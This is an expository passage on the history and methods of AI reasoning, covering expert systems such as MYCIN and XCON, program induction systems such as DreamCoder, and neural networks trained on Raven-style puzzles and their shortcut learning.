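Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but they are good evidence that it was about as good. It also never missed a treatable organism, whereas the student missed one three times. Some of its low ratings reflect disagreement among the experts. In one of the three cases where its advice did not win a majority, the experts split evenly, and the four who accepted the advice had prescribed the same drug themselves.

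However, the program worked from written summaries. Someone had already examined the patients and noted symptoms such as a purple rash or a week of headaches.

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) calls expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond their designers' original purpose and usually can't detect their own limits. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, the medical program MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and drugs, but none for illness or death. It also had no concept of the doctor, so it could not take into account what the doctor would do with its advice.

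McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient, and the program accepted this. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but no rule that amniotic fluid comes only from pregnant patients. One more rule would have fixed this error, but nobody can list all such rules in advance, and a program cannot detect that one is missing.

Hospitals never used MYCIN, mainly for reasons other than brittleness. Its developers dropped their plan to test it on the wards and stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978. They mention that it needed expensive computers, required doctors to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, and covered too few diseases to justify the effort.

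### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers the common sense that programs like MYCIN lacked. His team wrote down, in a logical language, facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that people who have died stay dead. They divided these facts into contexts with different assumptions, so that vampires could exist in fiction but not in biology. Lenat expected Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest largely by reading. Decades later, people were still writing its rules, though it already held tens of millions of statements and had taken something like 2,000 person-years of work.

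It is hard to say how well Cyc worked, because Lenat's company kept most of it private and outsiders never published a systematic evaluation. One of the few public comparisons was Project Halo, in the early 2000s, in which three teams each had a few months to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus. Their programs then answered unseen exam questions about as well as a typical human candidate. Cyc did not beat the other two programs, which had no comparable store of general knowledge. The test was narrow, and chemistry questions may not need much common sense. But if Cyc's common sense had made it much better at new subjects, the test might have shown some sign of it.

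### XCON

XCON, first called R1, did a narrower and more profitable job. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers in many combinations of parts, and its staff had to check that each order would work. *R1*, a paper by the program's creator (McDermott, 1980), describes how XCON took a customer's order and drew diagrams of where everything should go. A typical system had about 90 components. The rules determined what the program did at each step, so it could build one acceptable layout without trying alternatives.

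According to the Middlesex University lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the same task. The rules worked partly because engineers had designed the components and knew exactly how they fitted together.

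But DEC kept releasing new components, so XCON needed new rules. Polit (1984), writing from inside the company in *R1 And Beyond*, reports that XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived in 1980 and 2,500 by 1984. The engineers who took it over needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon University, before they could maintain it themselves. By 1984, DEC was putting new staff through a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

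By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, as Soloway, Bachant and Jensen report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987). The system still performed well, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC was rewriting it in a new language.

*Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes the Hubble system as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to enter regular operation.

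### Why the rules run out

"Brittleness" covers several problems that have different causes, and fixing one does not fix the others.

MYCIN's developers called getting knowledge out of experts the "critical bottleneck". Experts could judge a case more easily than they could state their rules, and their first attempts at rules were often too general. The most productive method was to run the program on a case, show an expert the mistake and ask what was missing. A trained programmer had to act as go-between. When experts used different concepts, the team's best solution was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. The team also considered having a program read journal articles, but simplifying the articles for the program would have taken as much thought as writing the rules. Programs that learn rules from examples avoid some of this work, but MYCIN's developers lacked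 the resources to try them.

MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, because the drug can discolour developing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can see that stained teeth matter less than a child's life if no other drug will work. The rule contains only the age limit, so a programmer has to add that exception separately, along with any exceptions to it. *Major Lessons from This Work* points out that a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion in medicine, whereas a mathematical theorem stays proved. MYCIN mostly coped by collecting evidence for and against each possibility and deciding only at the end, which helps with conflicting evidence but not with an exception nobody has written down. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) observes that programs of this kind mostly use ready-made tactics rather than first principles, and often contain no statement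 of where their knowledge stops applying.

Adding rules doesn't help if the concepts are wrong for the problem. Chemists cannot answer some questions about molecules with ball-and-stick models, however many facts they add, because the answers depend on how electrons are distributed. MYCIN's developers admit that they were always tempted to add rules before rethinking their concepts, which delayed the discovery of such problems. Everyday concepts are even harder because the right description changes with the context, as with Mitchell's bridges. People switch between descriptions easily, but a program with a fixed logical vocabulary can use only the forms its designers provided.

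Finally, someone has to turn the world into symbols. A symbol's name doesn't affect how a program runs, so nothing inside the program connects "parent" to actual parents. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem. In practice, a person usually supplies the connection. A doctor recognised the rash for MYCIN, and Lovett and Forbus redrew the Raven's puzzles for their program. Researchers spent decades writing rules to recognise objects in photographs, with limited success.

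Deep networks did much better. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, which involved sorting photographs into a thousand categories, a deep network almost halved the previous error rate. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) write that vision researchers then quickly abandoned their hand-engineered methods. They also count grounding concepts in perception among the strengths of networks. The ImageNet result is strong evidence that networks can recognise things, but much weaker evidence that they can reason about what they have recognised, an area they described in 2021 as still in its infancy for networks.

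### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew a general conclusion from this history. He argues that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes these programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, he argues, search and learning win in the long run, since they keep improving with more of it. He concludes that researchers should build in ways of discovering things instead of what people have already discovered.

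The history of computer vision supports Sutton's argument, and so does XCON, whose growth depended on how many rules people could write and maintain. Chess supports it less clearly, because Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions but evaluated them with a formula that experts had tuned by hand.

Sutton objects to the knowledge of a particular subject that people write into a program, in whatever form, not to symbols themselves. Chess programs and satisfiability solvers both search through symbolic possibilities, and both benefit from faster computers.

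The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued for built-in structure a year earlier, in *Deep Learning* (2018). He pointed out that successful vision networks depend on convolution, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, so a network that learns to recognise a circle in the top left corner can also recognise one in the bottom right. Marcus conceded that a network with unlimited data might need little help of this kind, but data are always limited, and built-in structure reduces how much a network needs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also used convolution as an example in his 2019 reply to Sutton, arguing that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the network.

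Convolution, however, builds in much less knowledge than MYCIN's rules. It encodes one general fact about images and nothing about particular objects. Sutton accepts it in his essay. Later vision transformers did without most of this structure and matched or beat convolutional networks when trained on enough images, which suggests that such structure matters most when data are scarce.

Marcus also argues that networks need something more like algebra, with explicit operations on variables. His example is the invented word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People can use the word correctly as soon as they hear the definition, and Marcus wrote that deep learning had no way to learn from such definitions. That is no longer true, since today's language models can easily use a new word defined in their prompt. Bengio and colleagues agree with Marcus that bigger networks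 will not be enough, and that machines need to handle variables and recombine pieces of knowledge. But they want networks to do this with learned vectors instead of hand-designed symbols.

Sutton's examples are all tasks for which nobody could write down a complete and practical method. But for addition, people already have a rule that is correct for numbers of any length, so a network that learns to add from examples can at best match its accuracy, and usually needs much more computation to do so.

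## Can a symbolic system learn concepts it was not given?

The soybean program learned rules from a few hundred diagnoses, but those rules could use only terms that people had chosen, such as leaf spots and seed colours. A system that could add its own terms would need much less of the manual work that XCON required from its engineers. Most attempts to build one use program induction, which means searching for a program that reproduces some examples and then running it on new inputs.

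### Trading fit against length

Any set of examples fits many programs, including long ones that just store the answers. Program induction therefore favours programs that are short as well as accurate. Bayes' rule gives the exact trade:

P(program | examples) ∝ P(examples | program) × P(program)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well the program fits. The second is the prior, the program's probability before anyone looks at the examples, and shorter programs have higher priors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of lengths, so the most probable program is also the one with the smallest total of

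bits to write the program + bits to correct its mistakes

Suppose a language has 40 operations, all equally likely at every step, so that specifying each one takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. A program of five operations gets nine out of ten letter-string examples right, with one wrong letter in the tenth. The program takes 27 bits, and correcting the mistake takes another 8, enough to identify one example out of ten and one letter out of 26. The total is 35 bits, so this program is preferred to a seven-operation program that gets all ten right but takes 37. But if there are twenty examples and two of them break the simple rule in the same way, the corrections take 18 bits and bring the total to 45, so the longer program is preferred because it handles the recurring exception in code.

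### How fast the search grows

The formula can rank programs only after a search has found them. With forty operations to choose from, there are 40⁵, or about 100 million, possible sequences of five operations and about 6.6 trillion of eight. A computer that tested a million programs a second would finish the first set in under two minutes and the second in about 76 days, and many useful programs are longer than eight operations.

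As Ellis, Wong and colleagues explain in *DreamCoder* (2020), the work grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step and depth is the length of the program. Engineers have usually kept both small by hand. They design a domain-specific language, a small set of operations for one kind of problem, so that the programs they want are short, and they write a search method to suit it. Microsoft Excel includes a tool of this type, which can turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." after being given the example of "Alan Turing" becoming "A.T.". But each new kind of problem needs a new language, which brings back the bottleneck that MYCIN's developers complained about.

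### Learning a character from one example

Handwriting suits program induction because people produce letters with a short series of actions. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program for a capital T might draw a straight line to the right, lift the pen, put it down partway along that line, and draw a straight line down.

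BPL was first trained on images and pen-movement recordings of 964 characters from 30 alphabets. It learned a library of short movements, which movements tend to follow which, and how much people's copies of the same character vary. To make up a new character, it picks a number of strokes, builds each one from the library, and starts each either at an independent position or at the beginning of, at the end of, or partway along an earlier stroke. The result is a program for drawing the character, and running it with small random changes in movement, position and slant gives a slightly different copy each time.

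To recognise a character, BPL works backwards from a single image to the five best programs that could have drawn it. It then adjusts each program to a second image and calculates how probable that image would be if both showed the same character.

In the main test, a person or program saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from one alphabet, all drawn by another person. Guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. The 40 people tested were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time, although they answered quickly and had no incentive to be careful. BPL was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, and the best neural network of the day, which had trained on many distorted copies of the images, was wrong 8.0 per cent.

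The same three researchers later tested a newer type of network, which learns by practising thousands of miniature tests of this kind. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, compare it with BPL after training on all 30 alphabets and on only five:

| System | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets (two different sets) |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
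| Ordinary convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Prototypical network (2017 design) | 13.7% | 30.8% and 29.3% |

The comparison favours BPL somewhat, because it learned from pen movements while the networks saw only images. Networks have also caught up on the original test when given more training data, so BPL's remaining advantage is that it needs so little. By 2019 one network had reached an error rate of 1.5 per cent, after its designers quadrupled the number of training characters by counting rotated copies as new ones. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) describes recent methods as almost perfect on these characters, so the test no longer separates good methods from each other.

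BPL could also draw copies of a new character. Judges who saw nine copies drawn by people and nine drawn by BPL picked out the machine's work 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Building characters out of parts helped with both drawing and recognition. When the researchers restricted BPL to a single stroke per character, judges identified its drawings 65 per cent of the time, and errors on the recognition test rose from 3.3 to 14.0 per cent.

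BPL learns new characters very well, but Lake and colleagues built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes, along with the four ways of placing a stroke. They also point out that BPL has no explicit knowledge of symmetry, parallel lines or optional parts such as the bar across a 7.

### Growing the vocabulary

DreamCoder, the system that Ellis and colleagues built, can add to its own language. It starts with a set of training tasks and some basic operations, and repeats a cycle of three phases:

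1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the most promising candidates first. Ellis and colleagues call this phase "waking".
2. It looks for code that several solutions share and adds it to the library as a new function. This is "abstraction".
3. It trains a neural network to predict, from a task's examples, which functions the solution will use. This is "dreaming".

In the second phase, DreamCoder minimises the combined length of its library and all its solutions, with the solutions rewritten using that library. Suppose ten solutions contain the same six operations. Writing them out every time takes 60 operations. Making them a library function takes 16, with six for the definition and one for each of the ten calls. Every later choice then has 41 options instead of 40, but this adds less than a twentieth of a bit to each.

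Shared code is often hard to spot because programs that do similar things can look quite different. One of DreamCoder's early programs doubles every number in a list, and another subtracts one from every number. Both apply an operation to every item, but this becomes clear only after they are rewritten. Even these two small programs have about 100 trillion possible rewritings, which DreamCoder stores in a compact form that takes minutes to compute. The common part is "map", a standard function in modern programming languages. It has a variable where the doubling or subtracting goes, so it also works with operations that are new to DreamCoder.

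The third phase needs far more practice material than the 100 to 200 tasks people typically supply. DreamCoder makes its own by assembling random programs from its library, running them to create new problems, and solving those problems. The network trains half on these "dreams" and half on the real tasks. As the library improves, the dreams become more complex and therefore more useful.

The library and the network together shrink the search, which began with 6.6 trillion sequences of eight operations. If 20 new functions shorten the solution from eight steps to four, the search covers 60⁴ sequences, or about 13 million. If the network can then narrow each choice to ten likely functions, only 10,000 sequences remain.

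On number lists, DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list, then used it to build one that finds the largest number, then used that to build one that finds the nth largest. With this last function, it took under ten minutes to find a five-call program that sorts a list by taking the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

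Researchers also tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition. Before learning, it solved 3.7 per cent of them within ten minutes each. After training on 128 other problems, it solved 79.6 per cent. Given as much computing time as the competition allowed, it solved 84.3 per cent, slightly more than the best entrant's 82.4. The competition supplied a separate hand-made set of operations for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used a single learned library for all of them.

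Ellis and colleagues tested versions of DreamCoder that added whole solutions to the library without looking for common parts. These solved fewer new problems, so the gains did not come from storing old answers. In drawing and block-building, the full system came to solve nearly all the problems it had not trained on, while no version without the library or the network solved more than 60 per cent. The network therefore matters a great deal, but it only guides the search, and the concepts themselves are readable code.

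Inductive logic programming, an older branch of symbolic AI, does something similar with logical rules. It starts with some facts and examples and looks for rules that connect them. A predicate is the name of a property or relation, such as "mother", and predicate invention means adding one that nobody supplied. Suppose a system knows who is whose mother and father, and has to learn "grandparent":

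```
Without a new predicate
  grandparent(X, Z) if mother(X, Y) and mother(Y, Z)
  grandparent(X, Z) if mother(X, Y) and father(Y, Z)
  grandparent(X, Z) if father(X, Y) and mother(Y, Z)
  grandparent(X, Z) if father(X, Y) and father(Y, Z)

With a new predicate
  p1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)
  p1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
  grandparent(X, Z) if p1(X, Y) and p1(Y, Z)
```

We would call p1 "parent". It saves only one rule here but more later, since learning "great-grandparent" takes eight more rules without p1 and one more with it. Finding such a predicate is difficult because all the examples are of grandparents, and none is labelled as an example of p1.

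### How far search gets without a network

Case and Danger (2026) wanted to see how well a system could do on ARC puzzles without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's example grids, again trading off errors against length. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most promising candidates and keeps the best. Built-in pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search towards likely candidates. AlexNot produces a range of possible human-readable programs, with a rough probability for each.

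AlexNot scores 13.33 per cent on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. That set has 120 puzzles (*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, 2026), so AlexNot solves 16 of them. It uses 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. Case and Danger calculate that this is over 5,000 times cheaper than the top three entries in the 2025 ARC contest.

*ARC Prize 2025* reports that the third of those entries scored 12.64 per cent and the winner, NVARC, 24.03 per cent, so AlexNot is level with third place at best. The comparison is loose because the contest entries faced private puzzles, while AlexNot was tested on public ones, which anyone can study while writing a solver. With only 120 puzzles, luck could also shift a score like AlexNot's by about six percentage points either way. There is much less doubt about its low cost.

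AlexNot can process all 240 hidden contest puzzles in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all of the contest's time limit for another system. Case and Danger used that time to run NVARC. ARC Prize, the contest's organiser, describes NVARC as a combination of networks that relies on large amounts of artificial training data. Its main network also uses test-time training, adjusting its weights on each puzzle's examples before answering that puzzle.

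Together, AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's own 24.03. AlexNot may not account for the whole gain, because the leaderboard and the final ranking use different sets of puzzles. If the improvement is real, AlexNot must solve some puzzles that NVARC misses. Both are now far behind the best contest entries. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22 per cent for a language model that writes and tests programs.

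The general method also works beyond coloured grids. Case and Danger made a version for differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. It recovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business using sparse, noisy measurements.

### Does the language already contain the concepts?

A common objection to all this work is that these systems only find what their designers put into the language. In one sense that must be true, because every program DreamCoder could write can already be expressed in its starting language. Similarly, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that people can learn a concept by testing a guess about it only if they can already express the guess.

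But being able to express a concept is little use if the system would never find it. DreamCoder could express sorting from the start, but without its library it would have had to search for 10⁷² years to find it. Its text-editing score also rose from 3.7 to 79.6 per cent without anyone giving it a richer language, so for practical purposes it had learned something.

A good way to test the objection is to remove a concept from the starting language and see whether the system can rebuild it. In the experiments on lists and text, DreamCoder started with "map" and with "fold", which combines all the items in a list, for example by adding them up. For another experiment, Ellis and colleagues removed both, leaving only a few basic operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and a general way for a program to call itself. They gave DreamCoder 20 beginners' programming exercises.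 After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved them all and rebuilt "fold", "map" and most of the usual functions for working with lists.

That is strong evidence that the concepts were not hidden in the language. However, people chose the exercises, which were the kind that introductory courses use to teach these functions, so some of the designers' knowledge probably came in through the exercises instead. The system still learned, just as students do from well-chosen exercises, but it depends on a good set of tasks to build a good library.

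DreamCoder's work on physics has the same limitation. The system received numerical data for 60 laws and identities taken from exam crib sheets, and started with arithmetic and some list functions. It built up vector algebra and a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both gravity and electric force, and found 93 per cent of the laws. The inverse-square pattern is a real abstraction, because it leaves out whether the force acts on masses or charges. But people had already chosen which quantities to include in the data for each law. Finding a formula that relates force, mass and distance is much easier than working out that mass and distance are the relevant quantities.

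The objection is strongest for ARC, where researchers have often started with languages designed for its puzzles. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) adapts DreamCoder to ARC with a new language of this kind and solves three times as many puzzles as earlier work. In *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Rocha, Dutra and Costa (2024) wrote a small language of objects by hand and gave it to their system as background knowledge. Such a language supplies many of the concepts a solver needs, such as what counts as an object. The solver must still find the rule for each puzzle, and having the language doesn't guarantee a good score. The solver in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2026) also has a specially designed language and does 235 times better than brute force, but it solves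 only 3.5 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

Ellis and colleagues think AI should start with general built-in tools, rather than almost nothing, and learn a specialised language on top of them, much as children begin with some grasp of objects and space. Rebuilding the basic list functions from almost nothing took about a year of processor time, and programmers already know those functions. This approach fits Sutton's advice fairly well, since the built-in tools are mostly ways of discovering things rather than facts about one subject.

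Moving a concept from one subject to another is harder. DreamCoder learned a separate library for each kind of task. While practising building towers from toy blocks, it learned a function for building bridges, which it can reuse with different settings. But this function is a procedure for placing blocks. It does not represent a bridge as something that joins two sides of a gap, so it would not help DreamCoder understand a bridge loan. Ellis and colleagues suggest that a system might one day learn a shared library for many subjects, but DreamCoder has not done so.

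## What do networks learn when trained on abstract puzzles?

DreamCoder needed only one or two hundred practice tasks, but people had to supply its starting language. A deep network trained on Raven's matrices can start from pixels, so nobody has to decide in advance what counts as an object, but it needs a huge number of puzzles. The Standard Progressive Matrices contain only 60, so researchers have written programs that generate similar puzzles by the thousand or the million. The record scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but how the early networks achieved their scores still matters because some of them made little use of the puzzle itself.

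### A million generated puzzles

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced 1.42 million generated puzzles, called Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), and used 1.2 million for training. Each puzzle has one to four rules, and each rule is one of 29 possible combinations of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. "Progression, shape, size" means the shapes grow along a row or column. "Exclusive or, shape, position" means the third panel has a shape wherever exactly one of the first two panels has one. Features that no rule governs can vary at random, as a distraction.

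ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising images, picked the right answer out of eight 42 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 12.5. Barrett and colleagues did better with a relation network, which has comparison built into its design:

1. A small convolutional network turns each panel into a vector, tagged with the panel's position.
2. One candidate answer goes into the empty place, making nine panels.
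3. A second small network, g, takes the panels two at a time and produces a vector for each pair. It uses the same weights for every pair.
4. A third network, f, turns the sum of these vectors into a score.
5. After all eight candidates have had a turn, the one with the highest score is the answer.

The relation network gives each candidate the score f(Σ g(y, z)), summed over all pairs of panels y and z. It got 62.6 per cent right. A ResNet that also judged one candidate at a time got 48 per cent, so most of the improvement came from comparing pairs. On puzzles with a single rule, the relation network scored 80 per cent when the rule concerned the number of shapes but 26 per cent when it concerned their size, perhaps because it was poor at detecting small differences in size.

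Those results are all on familiar kinds of puzzle. Barrett and colleagues also trained the network on seven restricted sets of puzzles, each missing something that every test puzzle required. The table also gives the best result on each test among seven networks from 2020 to 2025, as reported in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025).

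| What is new in the test | 2018 network, familiar puzzles | 2018 network, new puzzles | Best later network, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the particular puzzle | 63.0% | 62.6% | 99.1% |
| Sizes and shades between the practised ones | 79.0% | 64.4% | 91.6% |
| Two familiar rules that never occurred together | 63.9% | 41.9% | 97.7% |
| Two attributes that never had rules together | 46.7% | 27.2% | 93.7% |
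| A new combination of relation, object and attribute | 63.4% | 19.0% | 48.8% |
| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 30.1% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| Sizes and shades beyond the practised range | 69.3% | 17.2% | 39.3% |

The last row shows results for extrapolation, where sizes and shades came from the lower half of the scale in training and the upper half in the test. The rules were the same, yet the 2018 network dropped from 69.3 per cent to 17.2, barely above the 14.1 per cent scored by a network that saw only the answer choices. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may not have perceived the unfamiliar values properly. If so, it might have learned the rule "increasing" but been unable to tell which of two very large squares was larger, though we can't tell from the scores alone.

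Seven years of better designs have improved the results in the table unevenly. Networks can now combine familiar rules in new pairs almost perfectly, which is real compositional generalisation and more than many critics expected. But the network that scores 99.1 per cent on familiar puzzles scores only 22.2 per cent on extrapolation, while a network that picks out the objects before reasoning about them scores 39.3 per cent. Every network in the comparison still performs close to chance on rules about the colour of shapes.

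The training may partly explain that. If the colour of shapes never follows a rule in a million puzzles, but often varies at random, ignoring it helps a network solve them. Barrett and colleagues think a person who could apply "exclusive or" to the colour of lines would almost certainly be able to do the same for shapes, but they didn't test people on this. They considered a human baseline misleading, since people come to such tests without a million practice puzzles. In informal tests, experienced solvers could score over 80 per cent, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions.

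### RAVEN and the majority vote

In 2019, Chi Zhang and colleagues complained that PGM, though large, was monotonous, and introduced RAVEN, a set of 70,000 puzzles with more varied layouts. Mitchell reports that the relation network that had scored 63 per cent on PGM first scored 15 per cent on RAVEN, while Zhang's best network scored about 60 per cent and college students about 84. Within a year or so, other networks had passed 90 per cent, which looked like rapid progress.

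Then Sheng Hu and colleagues found a flaw in the answers. RAVEN's generator made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle. The eight choices might be:

| Choice | Size | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | large | grey | triangle |
| B | small | black | triangle |
| C | large | black | square |
| D | large | black | triangle |
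| E | large | white | triangle |
| F | large | black | circle |
| G | medium | black | triangle |
| H | large | black | star |

Of the eight answer choices, six are large, six are black and five are triangles. Combining the most common features gives a large black triangle, which is D, so we can find the answer without seeing the puzzle. When Hu's team trained a network on the answer choices alone, it scored about 90 per cent. *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning* (Benny, Pekar and Wolf, 2020) independently reports the same flaw, with a score of 80 per cent for its answers-only network.

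A network can use this shortcut only if it can compare the answers with each other. CoPINet does this and scored 91.4 per cent on RAVEN, but it scored only 18.4 per cent when Benny and colleagues removed the part that compares answers. The relation network judges each answer separately, so it could not use the shortcut. It also had only 42,000 training puzzles, compared with 1.2 million in PGM. Its score of 15 per cent is therefore weak evidence that PGM had been too easy.

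Hu's repaired set, Impartial-RAVEN (I-RAVEN), uses every combination of three changes chosen in advance. With "large or small", "black or white" and "triangle or square", this gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 answer choices. Each value appears in exactly four of them, so every vote is a tie. Benny and colleagues instead repaired RAVEN by letting the generator alter wrong answers as well as the right one. On their version, the answers-only network fell to 17.2 per cent and the complete CoPINet to 50.6 per cent.

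It would be wrong to conclude that networks can't solve the puzzles without the flaw. Benny and colleagues' own network scored 86.8 per cent on their repaired set while judging each answer separately. Małkiński and Mańdziuk's network, PoNG, scores 95.9 on I-RAVEN, and a few others have published slightly higher figures. (Some of those depend heavily on the training recipe. One network with a published score of 98.5 per cent managed 70.4 when Małkiński and Mańdziuk retrained it in a common set-up.)

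A harder version of I-RAVEN changes which rules go with which attributes between training and test. For instance, colour always stays constant along a row in training but follows some other rule in the test. PoNG scores between 59 and 80 per cent when one attribute changes its rule, depending on the attribute, and between 32 and 45 per cent when two do. Both ranges are well above chance, so the network has learned something about the rules that it can apply to other attributes. But it has also learned which attributes usually stay constant, and it relies on this even when it no longer holds.

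*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's failures stem from networks learning shortcuts. It cites similar findings in education and animal psychology, so shortcuts may be a hazard for anything that learns. For example, a pupil might notice that the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually right. "Cheating" isn't a useful description of what the network does, since training rewards right answers and a majority vote produces them.

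Mitchell has a broader objection that repairing the puzzle set doesn't answer. Raven's matrices are supposed to measure abilities people pick up elsewhere, and intensive practice spoils the test even for people. A network trained only on these puzzles can't transfer its skill to any other task. PoNG's design also works on analogies between photographs, scoring about 92 per cent when the wrong options are random and 70 per cent when they are difficult. But it needed an image network already trained on millions of photographs, plus separate training on 150,000 photographic analogies, so the researchers' design transferred rather than a skill learned from the matrices. Lovett and Forbus's hand-built solver also had a narrow skill, though it needed no practice puzzles to acquire it.

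### Better wrong answers

A network can learn to ignore the puzzle if the wrong answers are badly chosen. *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) used simple visual analogies to test whether well-chosen wrong answers would prevent this. In each analogy, the top row has three panels that follow a rule, and the bottom row has two panels and a gap. The solver must choose which of four answers makes the bottom row follow the same rule, usually applied to a different attribute.

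Suppose the rule in the top row is "or", meaning the third panel contains every type of shape found in either of the first two. In the bottom row, the first panel has black and dark grey lines, and the second has dark grey and light grey lines. Under "or", the third panel would have lines of all three shades. Under "and", it would have only dark grey lines, and under "exclusive or", only black and light grey ones.

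In ordinary training, the wrong answers are random, so usually only one answer fits any rule. A network can pick that one without looking at the top row. Hill and colleagues tested this by hiding the top row, and a network still got 97 per cent right after long training. In their alternative, training by contrast, every wrong answer fits a rule other than the one in the top row. A network trained that way got 32 per cent right with the top row hidden, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

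Networks transferred rules much better after contrast training than after ordinary training. Hill and colleagues held back certain pairings, so a network might have practised carrying rules from shape size to line colour but never from shape size to line type. On the held-back pairings, when each wrong answer fitted a rule, contrast training gave 83 per cent and ordinary training 58. This comparison favours contrast training because the test answers resemble the ones it used. On an even mixture of both kinds of wrong answer, contrast training still led by 90 per cent to 79, and by 95 to 72 for the 2018 relation network.

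They also held back two attributes altogether, line type and shape colour, which are the two that defeat networks on PGM. After contrast training, the network got around 80 per cent. The test was easier than PGM's, with four choices instead of eight and a top row that demonstrates the rule on a familiar attribute. Even so, the result shows that a network can sometimes apply a known relation to an attribute it hasn't practised. The gain was smaller for sizes, shades and numbers beyond the practised range. When the wrong answers fitted other rules, a mixture of contrast and ordinary training got 62 per cent, compared with 43 for ordinary training alone. With random wrong answers, there was no real difference.

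Hill and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters more than an elaborate design. Their evidence is good, since a very plain network improved along with the specialised ones. But someone who knows the rules has to write the contrasting wrong answers, so these answers carry human knowledge into the training, much as well-chosen exercises did for DreamCoder. In a version of the task with numbers instead of pictures, hand-made contrasts gave a score of 89 per cent, while random answers gave 25, the same as guessing. Using a second network that learned to invent confusing answers brought the score to 62, so a machine can do part of this work, though not yet as well as a person who knows the rules.

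Training a network to label the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, as well as to solve it, can also raise its score. When Barrett and colleagues did this, their network's score rose from 62.6 to 76.9 per cent on familiar puzzles and from 27.2 to 51.7 per cent on new pairs of attributes, but fell slightly on extrapolation. Without such labels, PoNG's score falls from 95.9 to 79.7 per cent on I-RAVEN, and from 89.3 to 32.7 per cent on a version with extra lines drawn over the figures.

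### Building the rules in

A hybrid system can put this knowledge into the program directly. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to estimate the position, size, colour and type of every object in each panel. A fixed procedure finds the most likely rule for each attribute, works out what the missing panel should contain, and only then looks for the closest answer. The system therefore can't take a majority vote among the answers, and its scores on RAVEN and I-RAVEN are almost the same, 87.7 and 88.1 per cent.

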